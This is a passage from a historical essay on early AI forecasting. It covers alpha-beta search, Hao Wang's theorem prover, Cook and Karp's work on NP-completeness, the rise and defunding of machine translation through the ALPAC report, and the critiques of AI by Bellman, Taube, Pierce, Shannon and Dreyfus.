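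The saving is greatest when the program always tries the strongest move first. The number of final positions then falls from b^d to roughly 2 × b^(d/2), so the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. For chess at eight moves, 656 billion positions become 1.6 million, and 21 years become 27 minutes. But growth is still exponential, and each extra move requires about two and a half doublings of speed on average. The program saves nothing if it tries the moves in the worst order, so good judgment about moves still matters, although a mistake only slows the search.

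The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Newell and Simon with inventing alpha-beta, and McCarthy, Samuel and the Russian mathematician Alexander Brudno with finding it independently. In a passage quoted there, McCarthy said that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had missed it. Anyone who used Shannon's figures to forecast how much computation a good chess program would need would therefore have been too pessimistic by an enormous factor. The formula b^d gives the computation required by one search method, and another method may solve the same problem with far less.

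### Wang's program and the 52 theorems

In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang used an IBM 704 to prove theorems much faster than the Logic Theorist had. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports that his program proved all 52 of the *Principia Mathematica* theorems that the Logic Theorist had attempted, including the 14 it had failed to prove, in less than five minutes, most of which was spent reading input and printing. Proving more than 200 theorems took under three minutes, excluding input and output. Theorem 2.45 took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes and Wang's program about 3 seconds. The two programs ran on different computers, but the hardware probably accounts for only part of this 240-fold difference.

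Wang's program used no rules of thumb. Theorem 2.45 states that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. The program writes this as a line with an arrow, which means that if everything on the left is true, at least one formula on the right is true. It then simplifies the line:

1. It starts with "not-(P or Q) → not-P".
2. A formula loses its "not" when it crosses the arrow, so the line becomes "→ not-P, (P or Q)".
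3. The same rule gives "P → (P or Q)".
4. Formulas separated by a comma on the right are alternatives, so the program can replace the "or" with a comma, which gives "P → P, Q".

P is now on both sides, so the line can't be false. Every step removes one logical connective, such as "not" or "or", so the process always ends and the program never has to guess. Some rules split a line in two, so a long formula could produce exponentially many lines. The theorems in *Principia* are short enough that this doesn't matter.

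Newell, Shaw and Simon had rejected automatic procedures, arguing that one would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had chosen a particularly inefficient procedure. He added that their own method was more elaborate than the problem required and had still failed to solve it.

Wang's result weakened the argument from the Logic Theorist to human-level AI. The Logic Theorist had been impressive because proving theorems seemed to require judgment. If a mechanical procedure could prove the same theorems faster, proving them was poor evidence that rules of thumb would work on chess or on a manager's problems. Newell and Simon could fairly answer that they were studying how people think. Martin Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, notes that Wang's program received only the statements of the theorems and didn't try to produce proofs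 in Whitehead and Russell's style. Their answer defends the Logic Theorist as psychology, but it doesn't support the forecasts of what machines would soon do.

Wang's result could also have encouraged an optimist. A better method had just reduced thousands of years of computation to a few seconds, and nobody in 1960 could rule out an equally sudden advance in chess or translation. Such methods can be simple. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, called the combinatorial explosion the AI researcher's "natural enemy" and used a puzzle of McCarthy's to show how it can be beaten. Two opposite corners are removed from a checkerboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries one arrangement after another faces a huge search. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each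 domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible, and no search is needed to prove it.

Wang himself explained why his success might not extend to harder problems. In logic with only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives, a procedure can always decide whether a statement is a theorem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every statement once statements can also contain "all" and "some". Wang was surprised to find that every theorem of this richer kind in *Principia* belonged to a simple class that does have such a procedure, and by November 1959 an improved program had proved 158 of them in about four minutes. No such procedure exists for number theory as a whole. His programs also could not separate worthwhile theorems from trivial ones. One program generated and tested about 14,000 formulas in an hour and stored about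 1,000 theorems, far too many of them trivial.

Wang therefore expected computers to help mathematicians fill in and check proofs before they helped find new theorems. He gave no date, but he was right about the order. Computers checked full proofs of famous results, such as the four colour theorem in 2005, long before they discovered important theorems themselves. In July 1960, the Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that Wang called his results "slight so far, but better than I expected". IBM's new Stretch computer had proved 376 theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours coding them.

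### The short-range forecasts that had fallen due

By 1965 a forecaster could also compare some predictions that gave dates with what had happened. Dreyfus collected several, including two about machines that read print. Erwin Reifler, a linguist who worked on machine translation, made one. In a 1959 report, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel quoted Reifler's prediction as a failure and repeated the other as the best estimate he knew of.

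| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device that reads a whole page "at one glance" (Reifler) | August 1957 | 1959 | Missed |
| A "reliable and versatile print reader" (Bar-Hillel) | 1959 | 1964 | Missed |
| Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory (Gelernter) | 1960 | 1963 | Missed |
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon) | 1957 | 1967 | Not yet due, but programs play badly |

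Dreyfus's discussion of print readers relied on Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had built an early mechanical dictionary. In 1963 Oettinger expected these machines to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future.

The chess forecast still had two years to run, but progress toward it was easy to check. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on a full board in 1957, and Newell, Shaw and Simon followed with theirs in 1958. The 1958 program needed more than an hour per move, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Newell, Shaw and Simon rated all three programs as mediocre, and in October 1960 theirs lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus concluded that nine years of work since Los Alamos had produced only poor play on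 a larger board.

Simon announced a program that could find winning combinations in the endgame "as difficult as any that have been recorded in chess history". But it considered only lines in which it kept giving check, and a player in check has few legal replies. As in checkers, the program did well where the rules kept the number of legal moves small.

All three forecasts missed, but three is a tiny sample, and Dreyfus chose them knowing how they had turned out, to support his case that the field was stagnating. The doubters had been wrong too. Gelernter recalled in 1960 that the dominant opinion three years earlier had been that his geometry program would not exist by then. A missed date also doesn't show that a goal is impossible. Ray Kurzweil's company demonstrated a machine that could read most printed typefaces in 1976, 17 years after Bar-Hillel's five-year estimate.

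The tally still gave a sponsor in 1965 good reason to add years to any date an enthusiast predicted. It was less useful for deciding how many years to add, because nobody yet knew how late the programs for reading print and doing number theory would be.

Close reading would also have helped. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". The program had proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, one of the first theorems in any geometry course, and Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Newell provided better evidence in December 1962, when he admitted that most of the problems of organising the chess program, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver were still "unsolved to some extent". Because Newell had every reason to present the work favourably,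 his admission deserved more weight than Ashby's praise or Dreyfus's scorn.

### What nobody could have known before 1971

In 1965, even a careful forecaster had no general reason to think that clever methods like Wang's would reach a limit. Stephen Cook, a former student of Wang's, gave such a reason in a 1971 paper on theorem-proving.

Cook's central problem is to decide whether a formula made from letters joined by "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by setting each letter to true or false. With 60 letters there are 2^60 choices, about 10^18, and a computer that tried a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. Yet a computer can check any one proposed choice almost at once. Many other problems, including timetabling and planning delivery routes, also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

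Cook proved that a fast method for his problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, whereas trying every possibility takes 2^n steps. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that the same is true of 21 well-known problems, including finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all. Computer scientists call these problems NP-complete.

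Neither Cook nor Karp proved that fast methods don't exist. But people had been trying to solve these problems separately for years, and each failure was now evidence about all of them. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that when AI researchers applied the new analysis to planning, learning and game playing, the key problems seemed to be NP-complete or worse, and hopes of an ingenious breakthrough faded. Simon and Gelernter made their forecasts before this theory existed, so they can be blamed only for ignoring b^d, which was a weaker warning because a better method might always have turned up.

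### Hard in the worst case, and beaten anyway

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't rule out solving many practical cases quickly. Proving that a formula is always true means showing that no choice of true and false makes its negation true, which is Cook's problem. Wang's program had therefore solved hundreds of cases in minutes, thirteen years before Cook showed how hard the problem is in general. Engineers now routinely check chip designs with programs that settle formulas with more than a million variables. These programs exploit structure in the formulas that come up in practice, and they can fail on other formulas with only a few hundred variables.

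Many tasks also don't require the best possible answer. Playing perfect chess on boards of unlimited size is even harder than NP-complete problems are thought to be. But a real board has 64 squares, and a program only has to make fewer serious mistakes than a human champion to win.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. It used alpha-beta search on 480 special-purpose chips and examined up to 200 million positions a second. It followed checks, captures and other forcing moves further than other moves, as Shannon had recommended. It had a library of openings, and it scored the final positions with a formula that its designers had tuned with grandmasters' help. Shannon had advised in 1950 that a computer should "make more use of brutal calculation than humans", and Deep Blue took this much further than he had thought practical.

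The match was consistent with the arithmetic of 1950. At 200 million positions a second, three minutes allow a full search about seven moves deep, or about fourteen with perfect pruning. At 1,000 positions a second, the imaginary machine would reach between three and four, or between six and seven with pruning. A computer 200,000 times faster therefore searches only about twice as deep. Deep Blue usually reached about twelve moves, which was enough to win. A forecaster in 1957 could have calculated quite accurately how much more computation each extra move required, but had no way to calculate how many moves ahead a program would need to search to beat a world champion. The failures of the early programs showed only that it would need to search further than they could.

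McCarthy later remarked, in the passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs depend on the limited number of moves available in each position, and that the same ideas are inadequate for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, so a full search four moves deep would take the imaginary machine 45 days, compared with 13.5 minutes for chess. Programs did not beat the best Go players until 2016, after neural networks had learned to evaluate positions and select the few moves worth searching.

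## 1954–1966: machine translation, the first field to lose its funding

Machine translation went from front-page success to losing most of its American funding in less than thirteen years, while hopes for the rest of AI were still high. Its sponsors, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation, mainly wanted Russian science translated into English.

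### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and a computer printed English translations a few seconds later. Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University, had planned the experiment with the linguist Paul Garvin. Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program, which had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings.

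Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* collects 65 of the demonstration's sentences. Most are about chemistry, and many are nearly identical, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "They obtain copper out of ore". According to Asia Times, Dostert chose sentences with a simple structure, little ambiguity and a small vocabulary. The team then found rules and words to cover them, so the demonstration showed very little about how the program would handle other sentences.

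The rules used code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian word *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its code, 141, made the computer look back for a 241 or a 242. *Nauka*, "science", had the code 242, which selected "of", so *nauka o* became "science of". Other rules swapped two words, left one out or added one.

Dostert compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight. He forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules. He told journalists that a hundred would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary and about 17 times its rules. But enlarging a vocabulary also creates new problems for the words already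 in it, because a dictionary made for 65 sentences needs only the meanings its words have in those sentences.

### Why the first problems were easy

The simplest kind of machine translation looks up each word and prints its English equivalent, or several if the program can't narrow them down to one. This works surprisingly well on scientific papers, because technical terms tend to have one meaning within a field and an expert reader can guess the rest. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel agreed that such output usually gave a specialist the gist. But he thought this early success had misled people, because they had solved many problems but only the simplest ones.

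Bar-Hillel illustrated the mistake with a twenty-word Russian sentence, which might have tens of thousands of possible English versions if the program considers every meaning of every word. If the program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three meanings for each of the other four, 3^4 = 81 versions remain. It has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the versions and seems nearly finished. But the easy methods couldn't settle the last four words, and he expected those to take many times the effort of the other sixteen.

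Errors of this kind were still common a decade after the demonstration. The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) reproduces several machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. The US Air Force's system translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. Another translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets".

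### "The box was in the pen"

MIT hired Bar-Hillel in 1951 to survey the prospects of machine translation, and he organised the field's first conference the next year. His doubts became public early, when Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he found the difficulties enormous. In February 1959 he told the Office of Naval Research, one of the field's sponsors, that it was unreasonable to aim at translation that was both fully automatic and of high quality (Bar-Hillel 1959, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*).

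Bar-Hillel made his best-known argument a year later, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy looking for his toy box. A pen may be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. A reader knows at once that this one is an enclosure because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary contains that fact. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make the right choice.

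The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the world. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". The neighbouring words are the same, so a program that checks only which words are nearby will give "pen" the same meaning in both.

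When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can infer new ones whenever they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

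That was strong evidence about the programs of 1960, but it didn't show that no program could ever succeed. Bar-Hillel sometimes ruled out success only for the foreseeable future and sometimes altogether. He set aside "learning machines", and wrote that machines unable to learn would never consistently translate well. On the narrowest reading, he had argued only against programs whose knowledge people had to write in by hand. Bar-Hillel (1962) placed himself in a small but growing minority who were almost certain that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators.

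Margaret Masterman, who led a research group in Cambridge, responded to Bar-Hillel's pen example by setting a lower standard for machine translation. Masterman (1959) argued that fully automatic translation could be "reasonably idiomatic", and proposed looking for what his difficult sentences had in common.

### What Bar-Hillel thought would work

Bar-Hillel wanted to divide the work between a machine and a human editor. The machine would do the routine part and print several possible meanings where it could not determine the right one, and the editor would choose among them. He warned against having the machine always pick the most frequent meaning, because the translation would read smoothly and the reader might never notice the wrong sentences.

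Bar-Hillel expected translation centres of this kind to be possible within three to five years, at competitive cost and with a large saving in expert labour. This short-range forecast was half right. In February 1964 an Air Force centre in Ohio began full operation, and that summer it translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day, with editors correcting the output, but it didn't save money. Machines that could read print arrived later than Bar-Hillel had assumed, so the Russian text had to be typed, but typing made up only 11 per cent of the centre's costs. Editing and laying out the finished pages made up over 70 per cent.

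### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the head of the National Science Foundation, acting for all three sponsors, asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) the following April under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee finished its report in 1965 and published it in November 1966.

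One member, the psychologist John Carroll, compared three human and three machine translations of a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without knowing which translation a sentence came from. The human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Eighteen people who read Russian ranked the translations similarly.

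Machine translation was also slow when the committee counted every step in processing a document. The Air Force centre took 109 days on average, mainly because of queues, editing and production. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that paid specialists to translate at home, delivered 50 pages in 15 days. In a test, 23 translators averaged 8.7 words a minute whether they edited machine output or translated from scratch. The slowest translators worked faster when editing, while the fastest lost about a third of their speed.

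The committee's figures for cost and quality were as follows.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Committee's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output, unedited | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Machine output, edited | $36 | Fair |
| Air Force's own translators | $40 | Good |

Unedited machine output was by far the cheapest option, but it took longer to read. The committee assumed that 1,000 words took 0.16 hours to read instead of 0.08 and valued a reader's time at $10 an hour, so each reader added 80 cents to the cost. Before reading time was counted, unedited output saved $13.97 per 1,000 words compared with the Joint Publications Research Service, and that saving disappeared at the eighteenth reader. The committee counted every copy as a reader, and one agency made 175 copies of most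 translations.

That break-even point is less reliable than it appears. In another test the committee described, people read unedited output only 21 per cent more slowly than a human translation, and at that rate at least 65 readers would be needed to cancel out the saving. But in the same test, comprehension of physics texts was 29 per cent lower, a loss the formula leaves out.

A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also saw little need for machine translation, since the Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 a month. The committee preferred simpler aids for human translators. In a German trial, translators with ordinary reference books took 66 per cent longer than those with a computer-printed glossary of the technical terms in their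 text.

The report recommended that agencies support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting better translations soon. In a statement printed at the front, Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. This would have been an increase, since by the committee's count the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years. Officials had the statement included because they feared that the report, read on its own, might end support for linguistics too.

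### Objections to the report

Hutchins (1996) gives the fullest criticism, in *ALPAC*. He agrees that the translations were poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical, but objects that it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies, mostly for translation from Russian, and ignored commerce and other languages. He also thinks the true spending was nearer $12–13 million, because the reported total included computer equipment, work in Britain and the committee's own costs.

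Hutchins also objects to the committee's comparison of the 1954 sentences with output from 1964, which the committee found less readable. The 1954 program translated only sentences its builders had chosen, whereas the later ones, two of them still experimental, translated an ordinary scientific article. The comparison therefore can't measure ten years' progress, but it is good evidence of how little the 1954 demonstration had shown about translating ordinary text. Carroll's ratings don't depend on this comparison.

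The committee's estimate of demand was weaker than its tests of quality. Requests for one programme's free translations were five times what it could supply, but the committee dismissed them on the grounds that people always want more of anything free. This was reasonable for a committee deciding what the government should pay for, but it overlooked the usefulness of rough translation at almost no cost, which hundreds of millions of people later used online.

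### How the money ended

Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. But several projects had already stopped, and the report gave sponsors a reason not to resume funding. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's received nothing after 1963. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and fell to $680,000 in 1965.

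Nelson (1967), writing in Science, found only a few American projects left, including one at the CIA. Wayne State University continued its research until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. Research also went on in Europe and Japan, so the funding cut was largely American.

### The forecasts tested

For the next decade the pessimists were right about quality. Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, wrote that computers still "cannot predict meaning". Some systems were useful anyway. The Air Force adopted Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown work, in 1970, and the European Commission followed a few years later. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins with little human correction, because the bulletins' vocabulary and grammar were so limited.

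Progress on ordinary text came from programs that learned to translate. In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing rules and used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e), where P(e) is the probability that someone would write e in English and P(f | e) is the probability that f is its translation. The program estimated both from examples. It processed only a few words at a time, so it could not reliably determine the meaning of "pen".

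Neural networks replaced these statistical systems in the 2010s. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, now translate the pen sentence correctly. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought impossible, because text about toys, boxes and playpens contains enough clues about their sizes and uses. Weaver's proposal came closer to working than Bar-Hillel thought it would, though a model needs both the words around "pen" and what it has learned from billions of other sentences.

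Bar-Hillel's standard was the average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. Current systems meet that standard for much technical prose in the major languages, though clients still pay people to check legal and medical translations. He was right that machines would not meet it in the foreseeable future, but wrong that they never could. His warning about smooth mistranslations still applies, since errors are harder to notice in fluent text.

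Victor Yngve, who led MIT's project, made a better long-range forecast. He told the committee that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical some day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon the necessary knowledge would come. He was correct, but sponsors couldn't have used his forecast to plan a budget because it gave no date.

### Whether the rest of AI should have noticed

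Other AI researchers could easily have known about the case. Alan Perlis, a committee member, worked at Carnegie Institute of Technology, as Newell and Simon did. Dreyfus was already using machine translation as evidence against AI in 1965.

The technical warning applied directly to AI researchers, because any program meant to follow a story or give sensible advice would need the same everyday knowledge as a translator. In his statement, Pierce also warned that small-scale experiments with language had "proved seriously deceptive", and that the real problems appeared only with large grammars and dictionaries. Researchers who relied on small demonstration problems had good reason to test their programs on larger ones before putting dates on their predictions.

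The financial warning was weaker. The committee accepted two grounds for supporting research, intellectual interest and a clear practical benefit, and judged machine translation on the second. The large AI laboratories had few specific objectives to meet and no competitor like the Joint Publications Research Service, whose prices a sponsor could compare with theirs. Their funding was at risk mainly if a sponsor began to ask for practical results.

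Even in machine translation, knowing that the method had stalled did little to help predict when funding would be cut. The Air Force's annual spending on the research peaked in 1964, four years after Bar-Hillel's 1960 critique.

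## 1958–1968: the sceptics, their reasons and the replies

Bar-Hillel criticised a branch of AI he had worked in. Between 1958 and 1968 a handful of other people questioned the forecasts for the whole field. They all doubted that machines would soon match people, and for decades they were right. But some had poor reasons, which are little help in judging later forecasts.

### Bellman's letter

The first objection came within months. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, where Newell and Shaw also worked, read the published version of Simon's 1957 talk and wrote to the journal, which received his letter on 20 March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) jokingly recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted honour as a prophet: "Never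 make negative predictions." Negative predictions are riskier because a single success refutes them, while someone who predicts success can usually ask for more time.

Bellman also objected to Simon's vocabulary. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein) quotes Bellman as calling it "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what the words mean when applied to a machine. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, took him to be saying that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They replied that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

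This reply made their position harder to defend. A person who can think about logic can also think about other subjects, but the Logic Theorist could only look for proofs. If Simon had described what each program did, as Bellman wanted, his audience would have heard that one proved elementary theorems and another played fair checkers, and they would have seen the leap from there to everything the human mind can do. Bellman therefore had a sound reason to distrust the breadth of Simon's claims, but it gave him no way to estimate how long anything would take.

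### Taube and Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI. His first major argument relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. For any set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "these rules can't prove G". If the rules proved G, G would be false, so rules that prove only truths can't prove G, and G is therefore true. A computer that proves theorems follows rules of this kind, so there are truths that it can't prove.

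Taube concluded from Gödel's theorem that machines can't be intelligent. His argument also required showing that people escape the theorem's limit, but Muehlhauser (2016) found no sign that he had tried. Brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too. To be sure that the Gödel sentence G is true, a person must first establish that the rules never prove a falsehood, which may be impossible for complicated rules. And nobody thinks a mathematician unintelligent for failing to prove every truth. Alan Turing had made much the same reply in 1950, eleven years before Taube's book.

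Taube's second argument was that translation requires intuition, because the words of one language don't correspond one to one with those of another, and that computers have no intuition. He was right about the words, but he relied on Gödel again for the claim about computers. In his fourth chapter, he seemed to argue that machines can't learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers. Muehlhauser stopped reading there, so his low opinion of the book covers only its first four chapters.

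Taube was right that computers would not translate well in the 1960s, but only by luck. His argument relied on Gödel's theorem, and if the theorem had ruled out good machine translation in 1961, it would still rule it out in 2026, when computers translate well.

### Pierce asks how long

In the spring of 1961 MIT celebrated its centenary with lectures on computers, which Greenberger (1962) collected in *Computers and the world of the future*. One speaker was John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later led the committee on machine translation. He said he was no expert on computers, then described what the programs of the day did badly.

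McCarthy objected during the discussion, in an exchange that Muehlhauser reprints. He accepted what Pierce had said about current applications but called his general picture "almost completely false", saying it was static and relied on practices that were already going out of date. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered point by point. Minsky then offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and would eventually read handwriting faster too. Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

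Pierce lived to see machines read print. By the time he died in 2002, ordinary office scanners came with software that did it. But he had asked when machines would read, without ever denying that they would, and Minsky gave no date. As evidence of rapid progress, Minsky said that the IBM 704 was solving problems about ten times as difficult as it had two or three years before, but there was no agreed scale of difficulty for checking this.

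McCarthy also had a fair point that a list of what today's machines can't do doesn't show what later ones will be unable to do. Pierce avoided this mistake by making no forecast and saying that he did not know what would happen. He deserves credit for not making a bad forecast, but he didn't offer sponsors a better one.

### Shannon's different kind of computer

Claude Shannon, who spoke at the same event, came closer to giving one. He described a chart on which his friend, the mathematician Edward Moore, had arranged scientists by their opinion of computers. Those on the far right considered computers glorified slide rules, and those on the far left thought they were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", slightly toward the optimists.

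Shannon said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But the imitation may run far more slowly than the brain, and somebody must first describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He also thought that brains and computers worked very differently. One wrong connection would usually make a computer fail, while a brain could keep working with many faulty parts. Computers did one small operation at a time, while a large share of the brain's cells were active at once.

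For these reasons he suspected that efficient machines for translation or pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". No single component of such a machine would have a simple job that an engineer could describe, and only groups of components working together would perform a recognisable function.

In 1963 Shannon expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years. He wrote that networks modelled on nerve cells had a long-range future, but he expected little that was spectacular from them in the next decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The simulated networks of the time had a few thousand cells at most, and he put the number in the brain at ten billion (the current estimate is 86 billion). He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

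He had grown more cautious since 1950, when he listed translating machines among the possibilities of the immediate future. By 1963 he thought that a first-rate translating program would need some notion of meaning, and that giving it one would be a formidable step.

Shannon's forecast about networks held up well, since their most spectacular results came some fifty years later. His forecast about heuristic programs is too vague to score. His sketch of a different kind of computer also fits the neural networks of 2026 in an important way, because most of their individual units have no easily described job. These networks run on digital chips, but the chips do thousands of operations at once, and Shannon said only that efficient machines *may* require something new. He was the most careful of the sceptics not to conclude more than his reasons supported.

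### Dreyfus and the climber in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much longer and much less careful case. His informal talk at RAND in August 1964 grew into the paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* of December 1965. In it he argued that AI had stalled, that its programs lacked several abilities people rely on, and that digital computers were the wrong machines to supply them. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

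To show that AI had stalled, Dreyfus described a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by diminishing returns and disenchantment. He looked for it in four areas:

- **Game playing.** Chess programs had hardly improved since 1956.
- **Problem solving.** The General Problem Solver soon solved the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, but its problems of organisation remained unsolved.
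- **Translation.** Five government agencies had spent about $16 million, and had mainly learned how complicated language is.
- **Pattern recognition.** Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and recognise hand-printed letters, but programmers usually had to tell them which features to look for. One program that found its own features recognised only five letters.

Pattern recognition is a poor fit because, as Dreyfus admitted, it never had an easy early success. The other three fields fit well, and the missed forecasts he collected also support the pattern.

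Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited the standard anthology of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Each branch brings the climber nearer, which encourages him, but no tree is tall enough. Slow progress doesn't prove that an approach will fail, though, because the right approach to a hard problem can also be slow, so Dreyfus needed to say what the programs lacked.

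### The undefended rook

Dreyfus's best-known example comes from a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player notices that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended, then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that programs could do it, but the player had to notice the rook first. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before moving, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the rook by going through the pieces and their defenders. If the player had searched unconsciously, Dreyfus asked, why would he switch from such a fast and accurate search to a slow, conscious one as soon as he reached the rook?

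Dreyfus's own explanation was "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of many things that people never consider separately, such as the ticking of a clock that they notice only when it stops. He argued that cues from all over the chessboard make one part look promising in the same way.

The undefended rook was a poor example of something programs can't do. An opponent has at most 16 pieces, each with at most 15 defenders, so a program can find every undefended piece by checking no more than 240 pairs, which was easy even in 1965. The hard part is knowing which of the many facts about a position matter.

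Dreyfus treated telling the essential from the inessential as a separate ability, and here he had better evidence. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described a program that planned its proofs in logic. The programmers classed eight of its twelve rules for changing formulas as essential because they make large changes, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and the other four as inessential, such as the one that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential differences, then used the solution as a plan for the full problem. It was a good method, but the programmers had decided what was essential before the program started. A second program could make that decision only if somebody told it how.

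The third ability was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Listeners make the phrase only as precise as they need to. Dreyfus believed that a program had to settle every meaning exactly, and that it would end up in a loop because each word's meaning depends on the others. People combine all three abilities when they recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne. They compare it with a typical Cézanne, and may be unable to name any feature that all his paintings share.

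### Four kinds of task

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four classes, according to how far they depend on these abilities.

| Class | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Computers can do it |
| Simple formal: exact rules and a manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, checkers, the logic that Wang's program handled | Computers can do it, and had their only unqualified successes here |
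| Complex formal: exact rules but too many possibilities | Chess, Go, proofs in mathematics that has no decision procedure | Computers can do only a small part |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on context | Ordinary language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Beyond digital computers |

He believed researchers had succeeded with associationistic and simple formal tasks and wrongly took this as evidence that they would succeed with the rest. Significant progress on complex formal and non-formal tasks, he thought, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He thought digital computers were probably near the limit of what they could do.

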